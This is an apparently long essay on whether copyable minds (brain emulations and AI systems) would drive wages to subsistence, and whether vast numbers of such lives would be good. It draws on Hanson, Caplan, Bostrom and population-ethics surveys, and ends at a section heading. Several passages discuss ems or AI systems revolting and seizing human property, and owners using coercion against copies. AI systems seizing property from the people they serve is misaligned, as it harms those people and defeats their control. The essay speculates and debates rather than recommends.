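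A campaign that eradicated hookworm in the American South around 1910 provides some evidence for this. The disease rarely killed and was uncommon among adults, so the main effect of eradication was that children could learn more at school. Hoyt Bleakley and Fabian Lange found that fertility fell as a result. Studies of twins in Norway and Israel are less favourable to the theory. They found that an unplanned extra child did little harm to its siblings' education, although Galor replies that wealthy parents may cut the child's inheritance instead. France is also a difficult case, since demographers usually date the start of its fertility decline to the eighteenth century, long before mass schooling.

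If Galor is right, the cause of the escape would not limit the population growth of minds that can be copied. A copy of a trained engineer is already trained and takes none of the original's time to raise, so no one has to choose between many copies and well-educated ones.

### What people did with the slack

When income is close to subsistence, selection limits which values people can act on. A household that gives a tenth of its grain to the temple may lose a child in a bad year. Growth frees values from selection in the sense that a rich household can give away a tenth of its income, or spend it on music, with no effect on its survival.

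The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that growth also changes what people care about. People judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with their neighbours. When most of them live better than they used to, they worry less about staying ahead of others and become more willing to extend rights and opportunities. Congress passed the main American civil rights laws during the long boom of the 1960s, while segregation laws spread through the South in the hard times of the late nineteenth century. Friedman acknowledges that the Great Depression is an exception, since Americans responded to it with the New Deal rather than by turning against minorities.

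Hanson explains the change in values differently. For most of human existence, people lived as foragers in small bands with little hierarchy. Farming required hard work, obedience, marital fidelity and a readiness to fight, and Hanson thinks religion, social pressure and fear of poverty led people to accept these demands. As wealth removes that fear, people return to attitudes that come more naturally to them. He therefore expects less war and cruelty, more sexual freedom and more concern for nature. In schools and workplaces, however, he expects people to keep accepting rank and discipline, because industry depends on both.

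If a rich country stopped growing, Friedman would expect its tolerance to fade, while Hanson would expect forager attitudes to last as long as the wealth does. Both accounts are hard to test, because education, cities and democracy spread at the same time as wealth. If Friedman is right, a society needs continued growth to keep its liberal values, which is a problem if growth has to end.

### "This is the Dream Time"

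Hanson thinks that growth must end and that the freedom it brought is temporary. In his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, he calls the present by the name that Aboriginal Australians give to the age when their ancestors established the world's laws and values. He argues that our wealth cushions our mistakes, so we can act on false beliefs and on values that don't help us survive. He expects our distant descendants to live near subsistence, as our distant ancestors did, and to remember this era as the one when delusions drove history.

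His argument is partly arithmetic. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms to produce it with. At 2% a year, the limit would come much sooner. Output would grow by a factor of about 10⁷⁰ in 8,200 years, and each atom in the galaxy would then have to produce roughly as much as the entire world economy does today.

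Settling more of space would cause only a brief delay, for the reason Bostrom gave. Between year 10,000 and year 20,000, the volume that settlers travelling at the speed of light could reach would increase eightfold, while a population growing by 1% a year would increase by a factor of about 10⁴³.

An economy that has stopped growing can still be rich, however. If population stopped growing too, everyone could stay well off indefinitely. Hanson replies that some groups will keep multiplying, and he names the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, who already grow much faster than their neighbours. Suppose such a group makes up 1% of a population and grows by 2% a year while the rest of the population stays constant. It will equal the rest in about 230 years if its children stay in the group and have equally large families.

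That condition is hard to meet. Hutterite women had about ten children each in the mid-twentieth century and have far fewer today, and fertility in Utah, where Mormons are most numerous, has fallen below the replacement level. Rich societies seem to change the groups within them. Over a long enough period, though, selection should favour the groups that best resist that influence. Similarly, in *Economic growth and evolution*, Jason Collins describes a simulation of Galor and Omer Moav's model of parental preferences in which parents who prefer many children start to outbreed those who prefer well-educated ones after the Industrial Revolution. This result comes from a model rather than birth records, and it assumes that children inherit the preference.

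Hanson expects incomes to fall near subsistence "unless strong central controls prevent it", so he agrees with Bostrom that a singleton could stop the process. But he disagrees about premise 3, because he thinks people in a near-subsistence world would be "basically happy".

### Six ways to avoid subsistence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, answered Hanson with a list of six ways average living standards might stay well above subsistence. These include a singleton that controls population everywhere, and war, disease or natural disasters that keep numbers down. He also suggested that growth might have no limit, since nobody fully understands physics or the nature of value. Hanson had once written that he knew of no law limiting the economic value of an atom, but he replied to Dai that present physics is good enough to estimate a limit.

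Dai's fourth possibility is that ideas will compete with children for people's resources. A cause whose followers spend their money on spreading it, rather than on raising a family, can win converts faster than families produce children. Hanson asked why having children could not also be a good way to spread ideas. Many religions spread this way, so competition among ideas could push fertility in either direction.

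The remaining two possibilities matter most for the case against a singleton, because they would work in a world of many powers. With strong enough defences, a country could limit its own population and keep out invaders and migrants from countries that did not. Bostrom left this step open when he assumed that faster-growing societies would eventually dispossess slower ones. Hanson conceded that defence might keep incomes high in such countries, but pointed out that most people in the world could still be poor. Dai agreed that most countries would have to adopt limits before the typical person benefited. But each could do so without waiting for a worldwide agreement.

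Last, Dai suggests that rivalry itself might favour limits. A country's power depends on its machines as well as its people, so one that spends too much on raising people will have too few machines and fall behind its rivals unless it changes course. Hanson told him to learn more growth theory but did not say where the argument failed. The argument looks weaker for copyable minds than for humans, because a copied worker is software, and a country that builds more hardware can run more copies.

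### Too little selection

Fifteen years after the Dream Time essay, Hanson writes in *Dreamtime Drift* that he had seen the number of distinct cultures shrink and selection among them weaken, but had not asked what this would do to our own culture while the dream time lasted. In the past, a culture with harmful habits lost people and territory to its neighbours. Today wealth and peace protect it, and it has fewer different neighbours to learn from or lose to. The result is what Hanson calls cultural drift, in which a culture's habits can change quickly and little corrects them when they change for the worse.

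Low fertility is one of Hanson's main examples. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he thinks our civilization will probably fall and be replaced by less forager-like ones, perhaps built by the descendants of today's Amish and Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews). He thinks civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way other than mass death and fragmentation to keep cultures adaptive.

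Hanson worries about too little competition, the reverse of Bostrom's worry. His concern would apply especially to a singleton with a single culture, because no rival's success could expose its mistakes. But a habit can harm a culture's survival and still be good for the people who have it. Small families are the clearest case, because the fall in births that Hanson counts as a failure to adapt also allowed wages to keep rising. And people can sometimes correct a bad habit without waiting for their civilization to collapse, as they did when they gave up duelling.

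The Industrial Revolution disproves the claim that population always absorbs growth, but it offers little reassurance about minds that can copy themselves. In DeLong's simulation, technology growing at 1.5% a year would hold income at 120% above subsistence. If population responded to income a thousand times as strongly, the same progress would hold it only 0.12% above. More minds would presumably invent more, but even if technology grew a hundred times as fast, the margin would be just 12%. Premise 2 therefore remains plausible for minds that can copy themselves freely, though separate states might be able to impose limits if Dai is right about defence.

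## Hanson's economy of copied minds

Copyable minds would still need hardware to run on, and Hanson uses this to work out what they would earn. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), he supposes that scientists learn how small parts of the brain, such as single cells, behave long before they understand how the whole brain produces intelligence. They could then scan someone's brain, record the parts and their connections, and run the result, called an emulation or "em", on a computer. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works.

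Twenty-two years later, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) described a whole society of ems, from its wages to its swearing. Hanson thinks most of its inhabitants would find their lives good. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on Slate Star Codex, sees that society as an early stage of the world he fears.

### From $30 an hour to $1

Suppose businesses spend $30,000 an hour on contract lawyers, however many there are. With 1,000 human lawyers, each earns $30 an hour. One lawyer then becomes an em, and it costs $1 an hour to run her, including hardware, energy and a normal profit for whoever owns the computer. An investor lends her the money for a second computer to run a copy of her. The copy already knows contract law, so she can start work at once and repay the loan from her wages.

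At 2,000 lawyers the wage is $15, and a new copy still earns far more than her hardware costs. At 10,000 the wage is $3. Copying stops a little short of 30,000, when a lawyer earns just over $1 and one more copy would barely pay for her hardware. If businesses wanted more contracts as the price fell, there would be more copies, but the wage would still fall to the same level.

This assumes that factories can keep building computers. If they can't, ems will bid up the rent on the existing ones, and the owners will collect the increase. An em might then earn $10 an hour and pay $9.90 of it in rent.

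The lawyer also has to agree to each copy. In Hanson's version, she considers whether a copy would find life worth living at the wage it could expect. Most lawyers might refuse at $1.10 an hour, but this has little effect if a few capable ones accept, because their copies can fill the whole market. The wage therefore falls to about the lowest that any of them will accept. Hanson adds that there must be enough willing ems that they can't agree among themselves to keep wages high.

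In the book, Hanson estimates that once engineers have scanned about 1,000 competing people and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the hardware cost, or below $4 in the example. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor asked whether he meant wages 50% above subsistence or 1%. A reply below it, apparently from Hanson, guesses that 10% is typical.

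Hanson expects the em lineages that last to be those that get the best long-term return on everything they spend, including on leisure. Selection would not make ems as poor as possible. An em who copies herself for the sake of it will have many copies for a while, but they will earn too little to pay for more. An evening off would survive only if it made the next day's work better, however pleasant it was. On this point he agrees with premise 1.

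Stopping the process would be hard. In 1994 Hanson wrote that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban on ems would only delay them until some country allowed them, and that even a world government might miss secret copying. In the book, he accepts that strong global coordination could limit copies, but only with extensive surveillance.

### A labour force copied from a thousand people

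Lawyers earn more than janitors today partly because fewer people can do the work. Among ems this pay gap mostly disappears, since a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as anyone else. According to a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, an economics website, an em economy would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours because lawyers would no longer cost more.

Because every worker costs nearly the same, employers choose the best. Hanson expects copies of about 1,000 people to earn most of the wages, and he compares their ability to that of Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. All the copies of one person form a "clan". Its members trust each other more than identical twins do, and they borrow money, bargain over wages and take part in politics as a group. A clan can also train one member and then copy her, which spreads the cost of her education over thousands of workers.

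Many copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", would exist for only a few hours. He expects them to do most of the work, because they cost a half or a third as much as a worker who also needs evenings and weekends. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who is copied after one good night's sleep. The hospital runs a copy until it gets tired, deletes it, and starts another from the same morning. In a variation, one em takes a holiday every day, while a thousand copies made each morning go to work remembering a life of holidays.

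Many people would regard the end of a spur as a death. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some ems would compare it to being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only the hours after the copy was made. Clans that took this view could accept work that others refused, so the view would spread whether or not it was correct.

A typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed, because most jobs benefit from the extra speed and the cost of hardware rises only in proportion to it. At that speed, ems would notice delays even in signals travelling at the speed of light, and two ems could meet comfortably in virtual reality only if their computers were within 15 kilometres of each other. Ems would therefore crowd into a few hot, dense cities.

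### Doubling every month

The world economy now takes about fifteen years to double. Ems would remove one obstacle to faster growth, since a factory can produce the hardware for a worker as quickly as any other machine. Hanson estimates that today's factories could make machines equal to their own in one to three months. He also notes that farming societies grew much faster than foragers, and industrial societies much faster than farmers. Another jump of similar size would mean a doubling time between a week and a month. In the book he assumes one month.

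Humans could not earn a living in this economy, but at the start they would own all of it. Twelve doublings multiply wealth by 4,096, so $10,000 that kept pace with the economy would become about $41 million in a year. People who owned only their ability to work would gain nothing. Hanson therefore advised readers in 1994 to spread their savings across many kinds of assets. He also advised governments to tax ems rather than ban them, and give the money to people who lost their wages. He noted that this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich, because each em would be poorer than the people receiving the money.

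Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a list of ten criticisms on Econlib. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from scarce materials to zoning laws, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. Hanson replied on Econlib (2016) that similar obstacles must have delayed farming and industry without stopping them, and that the first city to remove its obstacles might come to dominate the world. Caplan answered that faster growth means overcoming bottlenecks ever faster.

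Caplan is right that two earlier jumps in growth are weak evidence for a third. But even with slower growth, wages would still fall to the cost of hardware as long as copies can multiply faster than the economy grows. The growth rate matters far more to humans, whose comfortable retirement depends on the return on their investments.

### Why Hanson thinks ems could live well

Hanson expects poor ems to be short of spare time, working perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. They need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or dirt, because they have no biological bodies. A beautiful virtual house costs little more than an ugly one, and clans can share the cost of excellent entertainment among huge audiences. Most jobs would be at least modestly challenging, since simpler machines would do the dullest work. Being poor would also carry less shame than in a rich country, because nearly everyone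 else would be poor too.

Hanson thinks ems would become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience, but they could afford to retire by slowing down. If running an em at full speed costs $1 an hour, it costs $8,760 a year. At a thousandth of that speed it costs $8.76, which an em with $876 in savings could pay forever from 1% interest. She would experience less than nine hours a year. Interest rates would be much higher in a fast-growing economy, so she could live faster. Living slowly would still be dangerous because the world would change quickly around her, and a war could destroy her computer before she had heard of the dispute.

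These arguments show that near-subsistence pay need not mean misery, but they don't settle whether it would be good to create trillions of such lives. They also depend on somebody having a reason to provide the comforts. An em who owns her hardware can choose a pleasant virtual home, but an em with an owner has to rely on the owner to provide one.

### Would owners use force?

Caplan asks why owners would not threaten ems with the pain and hunger that Hanson says they could avoid. Hanson argues in the book that employers today almost never use pain, which suggests that it does little for workers in advanced jobs. Caplan replies that employers don't use pain because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of execution.

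Caplan (2016) then explained why he expects most ems to be slaves in effect. Most people would feel little sympathy for software, so the law would not protect it. Humans would choose the first brains to copy and could pick docile ones. Copying would also let owners find out how much a slave can produce. Past slave owners often did not know this, and those who set quotas too high punished people who were already doing their best. An owner of ems could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and demand the same of all the others. Caplan does not find this outcome horrifying, but only because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

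Hanson had already argued against this view in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He thinks complete control over workers suits simple tasks such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Slaves in skilled jobs usually had some freedom and kept part of what they earned, because their owners needed their judgement. He expects most em jobs to be skilled. Someone who pays to make a copy can also treat the cost as a loan for her to repay, and so recover the money without owning her. Because early scanning would destroy the brain, the first ems would mostly be successful volunteers from a society that bans slavery.

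The book adds that low wages leave little profit in owning slaves. An owner who takes all the wages of an em earning $1.10 an hour keeps only ten cents after paying for her hardware, and he must also guard her. This removes the motive for seizing her wages, but he could still profit by frightening her into working harder. If fear made her 20% more productive, he would gain another 22 cents an hour, more than twice what he could take from her pay.

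So the dispute depends on whether fear improves skilled work, and the evidence on both sides is poor. The Soviet scientists based their first bomb on an American design that spies had obtained, and Stalin both threatened them and rewarded them generously. Hanson relies partly on the claim that slaves were usually a small minority, and puts them at about 10% of the American South's population. But the 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves in the slave states, about a third of the population. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economist Bradley Hansen objected that several statements in the post were wrong.

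In *My Caplan Turing Test*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson traces his disagreement with Caplan to the role of sympathy. As he understands Caplan, sympathy is the main reason most workers today are free, so ems would lose that protection if humans did not care about them. Hanson thinks workers in complex jobs are free mainly because freedom makes them more productive, and that this would protect ems too. He does expect exceptions, and warned in 1994 that thieves who stole one copy of an em could torture millions of copies of it into working for them, and that ems might be paranoid about security as a result.

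### A small risk repeated a hundred times a year

Caplan's last criticism concerns the humans living on their investments. Suppose each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property. A human year would contain many em generations, and Caplan calculates that the risk in that year would be around 40%. The arithmetic works if there are about a hundred generations, because

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

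A hundred generations is on the high side. At 1,000 times human speed, ems experience 1,000 years in one human year, which is forty generations of twenty-five years. The risk is then 18% in the first year and 33% over two years, roughly as long as Hanson expects the em era to last. These numbers are still alarming, but they rest on a starting figure that Caplan simply assumes. If the risk were 0.01% per generation, the total over a hundred generations would be only 1%.

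In 1994 Hanson considered whether ems might revolt. He noted that short people could kill all tall people but do not, partly because they would then worry about which group would be next, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Groups that live apart fight more often, so he advised against banishing ems or treating them as property. The book makes a similar argument about retirees. Workers today do not kill the old and take their savings, because this would threaten the legal and financial system they also rely on. Retired ems would need the same protection as humans.

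The argument about shared laws is stronger than the one about friendship, because few friendships could survive the conditions the book describes. Humans live far from the em cities, and a minute of conversation with a human would last nearly seventeen hours for an em running at typical speed. In a shorter assessment on Econlib, Caplan adds that humans would contribute nothing to the economy while owning most of it, and that ems would come to see themselves as a separate people. Hanson replies modestly that he offered a "reasonable hope" that humans would survive the em era, and that he can say little about what would follow it.

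Caplan uses this risk to criticise Hanson's scenario but does not expect it himself, because he thinks owners would choose ems too docile to rebel. In that case, humans are safe and ems may be slaves. If ems keep human personalities, as Hanson expects, they have a better chance of living well but also more reason and ability to revolt.

### Could competition strip minds down?

Bostrom feared that ems would hand over one mental function after another to specialised modules, until nobody was conscious. Hanson's model makes this unlikely at first, because it assumes that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it and so can make only limited adjustments. When a reader of Caplan's blog suggested removing self-awareness but keeping the intelligence, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part of the brain that could be cut out while the rest kept working.

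The reader, Tom West, answered that nobody could build an em without first learning far more about the brain, and that ems would then provide endless subjects for experiments. Alexander makes the same point. Researchers could test a change on thousands of identical copies, restore any that went wrong, and avoid most of the practical and ethical limits on experiments with living brains.

Alexander also describes ways to change a mind without taking it apart. Stimulants already help people concentrate, although nobody fully understands how the brain produces attention. An employer could apply the equivalent to the relevant parts of an em's brain and raise the dose whenever her mind wandered, since she would have no body to suffer side effects. The employer could also control her reward centre so that she wanted only to finish her task. Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality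 to save time, and Alexander expects this to happen within minutes. He regards an economy of ems altered in these ways as hardly different from his "Ascended Economy", in which automated companies trade only with each other and no longer serve anyone.

Selection could have similar effects even if every adjustment failed. Caplan expects employers to copy humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson objects that docility goes with neuroticism, which makes workers less productive. He adds that creative work needs people who take the initiative. These are good reasons to expect ems to have personalities, but ems might still have little time for anything except work.

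Hanson's reply about entangled brains is a fairly convincing answer to the worry about removing consciousness, but a weak answer to the worry about drugs. It may also hold only for a time. In 1994 he wrote that the era of uploads would end when people learned to modify brains substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds. The modular minds Bostrom described could appear then. Ems running at typical speeds might experience thousands of years before that happened, while only a year or two passed for humans.

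### AI before emulations

AI systems now draft contracts and write software, but nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson expected emulation to come first, and he assumed in the book that AI research would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Alexander thought in 2016 that AI would come first. He pointed out that engineers had built aeroplanes without copying how birds fly, and that researchers were still struggling to emulate a worm.

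The wage mechanism still works after this change, and it no longer requires what Hanson needed, capable people who would agree to be copied for little more than $1 an hour. A company with an AI lawyer can run another copy whenever the copy brings in more than its hardware costs, and the company keeps the earnings. Human lawyers then have to match the AI's price for the same work. Caplan accepts this part of Hanson's argument. He reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had almost completely agreed that intelligent machines would push wages down to subsistence for both humans and robots, though humans would consume far more than that.

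Wages need not fall at first. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson describes a model in which computers first do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, the replacement of workers can outweigh this effect and wages can fall. For example, an AI that drafts contracts but cannot negotiate them makes a good negotiator more productive. Once the AI can negotiate as well as she can, nobody has a reason to pay her more than the AI costs.

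Wages across the whole economy also depend on how fast everything else grows. The research group Epoch AI, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains that if AI workers multiply faster than railways and other physical capital, each additional worker adds less to output. The equation for a farming economy shows how large this effect could be, with capital in the place of land. If capital's share is 0.3, wages are proportional to

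(capital ÷ labour)⁰·³

A thousand times as much labour with the same capital would cut a $30 wage to about $3.80. Cutting it to $1.10 would take roughly 60,000 times as much labour, and more if capital grew too. In the lawyer example, thirty times as many lawyers was enough, because only one profession expanded. Copyable AI could therefore ruin particular professions long before it brought the whole economy to subsistence. Until then, computers would be scarce enough to earn their owners a large profit.

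The comforts Hanson describes, such as a virtual mansion or a slow retirement, are less reassuring when the competitors are AI systems rather than ems, because they are only worth having for a mind that enjoys them. Hanson could assume that ems would enjoy them because ems are copies of people who do. He has no similar basis for an AI system, which may enjoy nothing at all or have interests that no human shares. The point about entangled brains is also much weaker for AI systems. Neural networks are hard to take apart too, but the parts entangled inside them may not include anything people value. In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson notes that once human-like minds run on the same hardware as other software, the competition depends on which kind does each task better.

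Companies also have less need for pain, because they can train an AI to do what they want without frightening it. Caplan would welcome the change, since he thinks humans will stay in charge as long as AI systems are psychologically like robots. He assumes that companies can make them reliably obedient.

The reasons to expect protection of human property partly apply to AI systems. They have no old age to save for and no childhood friends among humans, but those that own property or make contracts may still want reliable courts. In a 1994 footnote, Hanson extended his advice about integration to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. He also recommended the same financial preparation whether AI or uploads came first.

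Premise 2 is therefore still plausible for copyable workers, but "subsistence" describes their pay, not everyone's income. People with enough capital could become rich while wages collapsed, as long as their property rights held, and people without capital would depend on others to share. Hanson's case against premise 3 relied on the workers being copies of human beings, so it is harder to apply to other kinds of workers.

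## Whether vast numbers of subsistence lives would be good

Hanson argued about the value of em lives with Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on the discussion site LessWrong. Armstrong rejected a Malthusian world of ems because he thought it would be full of death, short of individual choice and possibly full of pain. Hanson replied that Armstrong must then think most human lives in history were not worth living either. He suggested that someone with this view would mainly want people like himself to stay in charge. Armstrong denied this, saying he would gladly accept a future without mathematicians, academics or men, and without himself or any copy of himself, to avoid the Malthusian world. He did not wish that past people had never lived, but he would rather have improved their lives than have had more of them.

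Another reader asked Hanson whether people should work to bring about his em world or avoid it. He said it depended on the alternative. Asked to compare it with life now, he objected that nobody would face that choice, but added that trillions of ems with lives worth living, on top of the humans who would exist anyway, "sounds good to me".

According to premise 3, such a world would be bad. In his answer, Hanson assumes that the ems' lives would be good for them and that adding good lives improves the world. He also leaves out what else someone could do with the same resources.

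### Low pay and low wellbeing

A subsistence wage just covers an em's running costs. The neutral level is the wellbeing at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. An em on $1.10 an hour who likes her work and her friends may live well above the neutral level, while a millionaire with severe depression may live below it. Competition among copies pushes down pay, but it does not push wellbeing to any particular level. People easily confuse subsistence with the neutral level because "barely surviving" sounds much like "barely worth living".

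A separate worry is that many of these lives would be short. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect economic pressure to favour erasing a digital mind as soon as a newer one could earn more on the same hardware. Many minds would then start out mature and die soon afterwards, even though they could have lived for a very long time. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived long, these lives may be worse than their good moments suggest. Hanson told Armstrong that almost any competitive future contains a lot of death in a broad sense, but that how much terror individuals feel depends on how they think about it. This is a fair answer about fear, but it does not address the loss of the years these minds could have lived.

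### What poor people report

Hanson defended the value of poor lives in a post called "Poor Folks Do Smile". A 2014 post on Econlib explains why rich observers might misjudge such lives. People adapt to their standard of living, so a visitor from a rich country probably finds a slum more disturbing than its residents do. The post's example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose alarm about overpopulation drew on a taxi ride through a crowded part of Delhi in 1966.

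People underestimate how many others say they are happy, even in their own country. According to Mother Jones' *Are We Too Pessimistic About Happiness?* (2019), 90% of Americans say they are happy, but on average they guess that only 50% of Americans would say so. The average guess was below the reported share in every country on the chart. People may overstate their own happiness, however, so the gap does not prove that they misjudge how happy others are.

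Most international surveys find that poor people are less satisfied than rich people. The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. In the 2022 results, no country with an annual output below $4,500 per person averaged more than 5.5, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) also concludes from survey data that people living in poverty do not share the romantic view some outsiders have of it.

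Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, found a different pattern outside the industrial economy. They interviewed 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents, mostly in communities that live by farming, fishing, herding or foraging. Estimated income at most sites was below $1,000 per person a year, yet average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. Four sites averaged above 8, as high as in the richest countries, and the lowest averaged 5.1. Differences in household wealth explained only about 5% of the variation between individuals. Adding the village where each person lived raised this to about 35%, so something about the villages other than their wealth seems to matter a great deal.

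Galbraith and colleagues found higher scores than Gallup partly because they asked how satisfied people were with their lives. This question tends to produce higher scores than Gallup's ladder does, especially in poor countries. In one recent comparison of the same countries, the difference averaged one point, which is too small to explain scores above 8.

Very high scores may also reflect how people understand a survey. Cold Takes' *Hunter-gatherer happiness* raises this doubt about a study that reported an average of 5.83 on a seven-point scale. *Happy just because* used open-ended questions with 474 adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Borneo, and found average satisfaction only slightly above neutral. Most of those who explained their answer were dissatisfied, perhaps because people saw little need to explain moderate happiness.

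None of these surveys shows where on the scale a life stops being good for the person living it. If the neutral level is 5, Galbraith's least satisfied site is barely above it. If it is 2 or 3, almost every national average is well above it, though many individuals may not be. The philosopher William MacAskill guessed in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that about 10% of people alive today have lives below neutral. If the same were true of ten trillion ems, a trillion would have bad lives.

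The surveys therefore support Hanson's claim that people can live well on very little money. They are weaker evidence about a Malthusian world, because people with little money can still have slack. Only 64% of the households in the Galbraith study received any cash during the study period, and the others lived from land and water that they did not have to rent by the hour. A fisher who has caught enough by noon can spend the afternoon with his family, whereas an em in Hanson's economy has no such slack.

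### Trading years of life against poverty

Another way to find out how good poor lives are is to ask people how much life they would give up to avoid poverty. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, put this question to nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them extra years, but paying for it would put their household below the national poverty line for the rest of their lives.

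From the answers, the researchers estimated θ, the share of a year's wellbeing that a person loses by being poor:

θ = (wellbeing when not poor − wellbeing when poor) ÷ (wellbeing when not poor − wellbeing when dead)

Being dead counts as zero. If θ is 0, poverty doesn't make a year any worse, and if θ is 1, a year in poverty is no better than a year of being dead. The researchers suggest 0.75 as a reasonable middle value. A year in poverty is then worth a quarter of a year free from it, so ten years free from poverty are worth as much as forty years in it. Someone with ten years to live should therefore take the drug only if it adds more than thirty years.

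These results are less favourable to Hanson than the satisfaction surveys. In the second wave, the median estimate of θ was 0.95, which puts a year in poverty only just above the neutral level. We cannot learn from the answers whether such a life falls below that level, because Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is never worse than a year of being dead. They assigned a θ of exactly 1 to people who consistently refused the drug and said life in poverty was not worth living.

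But the poverty lines were far above subsistence in the richer countries. The American line was $16,800 per person a year, more than most people in the world have to live on. If life at that level were barely worth living, most lives on Earth would be worse. Respondents were probably reacting to the loss of things like their home and their standing among friends, as well as to poverty itself. Nigeria, where the line was only $950, had the lowest estimates, between 0.51 and 0.64. That may be because Nigerians know poverty better, or because they had less to lose.

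The survey also included a question about whole lives, which avoids the problem of sudden loss. 67% of respondents said that people in their country would choose 50 years free from poverty over 75 years in it. Someone who makes that choice must think that poverty removes more than a third of a life's value. But a poor life could still be quite good, so the result does little to decide between Hanson and Armstrong.

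An em copied into poverty, rather than scanned from a comfortable human, would never have been richer than her neighbours. But the first generations of ems would remember human lives with free evenings, so the survey's respondents may be a better guide to them than to later ems.

### Selection for wanting to live

Hanson predicted in 1994 that most uploads would value life "even when life is hard or short", because selection among copies would favour that attitude. The objection on Armstrong's side is that selection would favour it whether or not the uploads were happy. After enough copying, nearly every upload might say she was glad to exist, and this would be poor evidence that her life was good.

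Humans, too, can want things they don't enjoy. In an Econlib post, Caplan quotes Hanson's own observation that people expect they would choose money over sleep, and a useful internship over an interesting one, even though they expect these choices to make them less happy. On LessWrong, one reader recalled that mice can be made to seek painful brain stimulation.

Even a free decision to be copied may reveal little about the copy's life. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that some people would not identify with their copies. An egoist who felt this way might agree to be copied with almost no assurance about the copy's fate. Another participant thought that little selection would be needed if many people were already willing to create copies who would earn low wages. In that case, em workers might remain fairly ordinary people,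 whose reports about their lives would be about as trustworthy as ours.

A life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. A translator who took part in the argument with Armstrong was looking forward to a holiday, loved a husband and a cat, and had no wish to die. But if someone had proposed creating another person to live the same life, the translator would have asked why on earth anyone would want to. People who already exist have attachments and plans, and most of them fear death, so their continuing to live does not show that their lives have been good overall.

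However, the evolution of human mood may lend Hanson some support. In "Why People Are in a Generally Good Mood" (2014), the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues reviewed evidence that people feel mildly positive when nothing much is happening, even in very difficult circumstances. They suggest that natural selection produced this tendency because a good mood makes people more sociable, more creative and better at planning. Employers of ems would value the same qualities. If cheerful ems do better work, competition will preserve real cheerfulness as well as the habit of reporting it.

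On this argument, the first ems would likely often feel well, since they would be copies of capable and probably cheerful people. The argument is less convincing for ems produced by many rounds of selection and adjustment, because competition would preserve good moods only as far as they helped ems compete. Hanson also acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, that he "cannot confidently say" readers are wrong if they study such descendants in detail and still want to disown them.

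### The repugnant conclusion

Suppose Hanson is right and most ems would have lives slightly above the neutral level. Whether it would be good to create enormous numbers of them is a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

According to the total view, one population is better than another if its summed wellbeing is greater. Suppose a neutral life has a wellbeing of 0 and an excellent life has 80. Ten billion excellent lives have a total of 800 billion. Ten trillion lives at 0.1 have a total of 1 trillion, so the total view ranks them higher, although nobody in the larger population has a life much better than neutral. The view therefore implies that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this implication famous in *Reasons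 and Persons* (1984), where he called it the repugnant conclusion.

*Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives several reasons to distrust our repugnance. People can't intuitively grasp a number like ten trillion, or how small benefits add up across so many lives. They may picture a life barely worth living as a miserable one, although by definition it is good for the person who lives it. They may also imagine themselves among the ten billion who are better off.

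Michael Huemer of the University of Colorado defended the repugnant conclusion in "In Defence of Repugnance" (2008) without assuming the total view. With the numbers above, his argument starts with ten billion people at 80. The first change raises each of them to 81 and adds 9.99 trillion people at 0.01. This seems to be an improvement, because everyone who already existed is better off and the new people have lives worth living. The total is now about 910 billion. The second change puts all ten trillion people at 0.1. This also seems to be an improvement, because the total rises to 1 trillion, the average rises too, and everyone is equal. If both changes make things better, ten trillion people at 0.1 are better than ten billion at 80.

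The redistribution is easier to doubt than the addition, because it takes almost everything from ten billion people to give each of the others 0.09, a gain they might hardly notice. Someone can reject this step if they think a great loss to one person can matter more than tiny gains to any number of others. But they then have to accept that a population with higher total welfare, higher average welfare and perfect equality can still be worse.

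### Ways to avoid it, and what they cost

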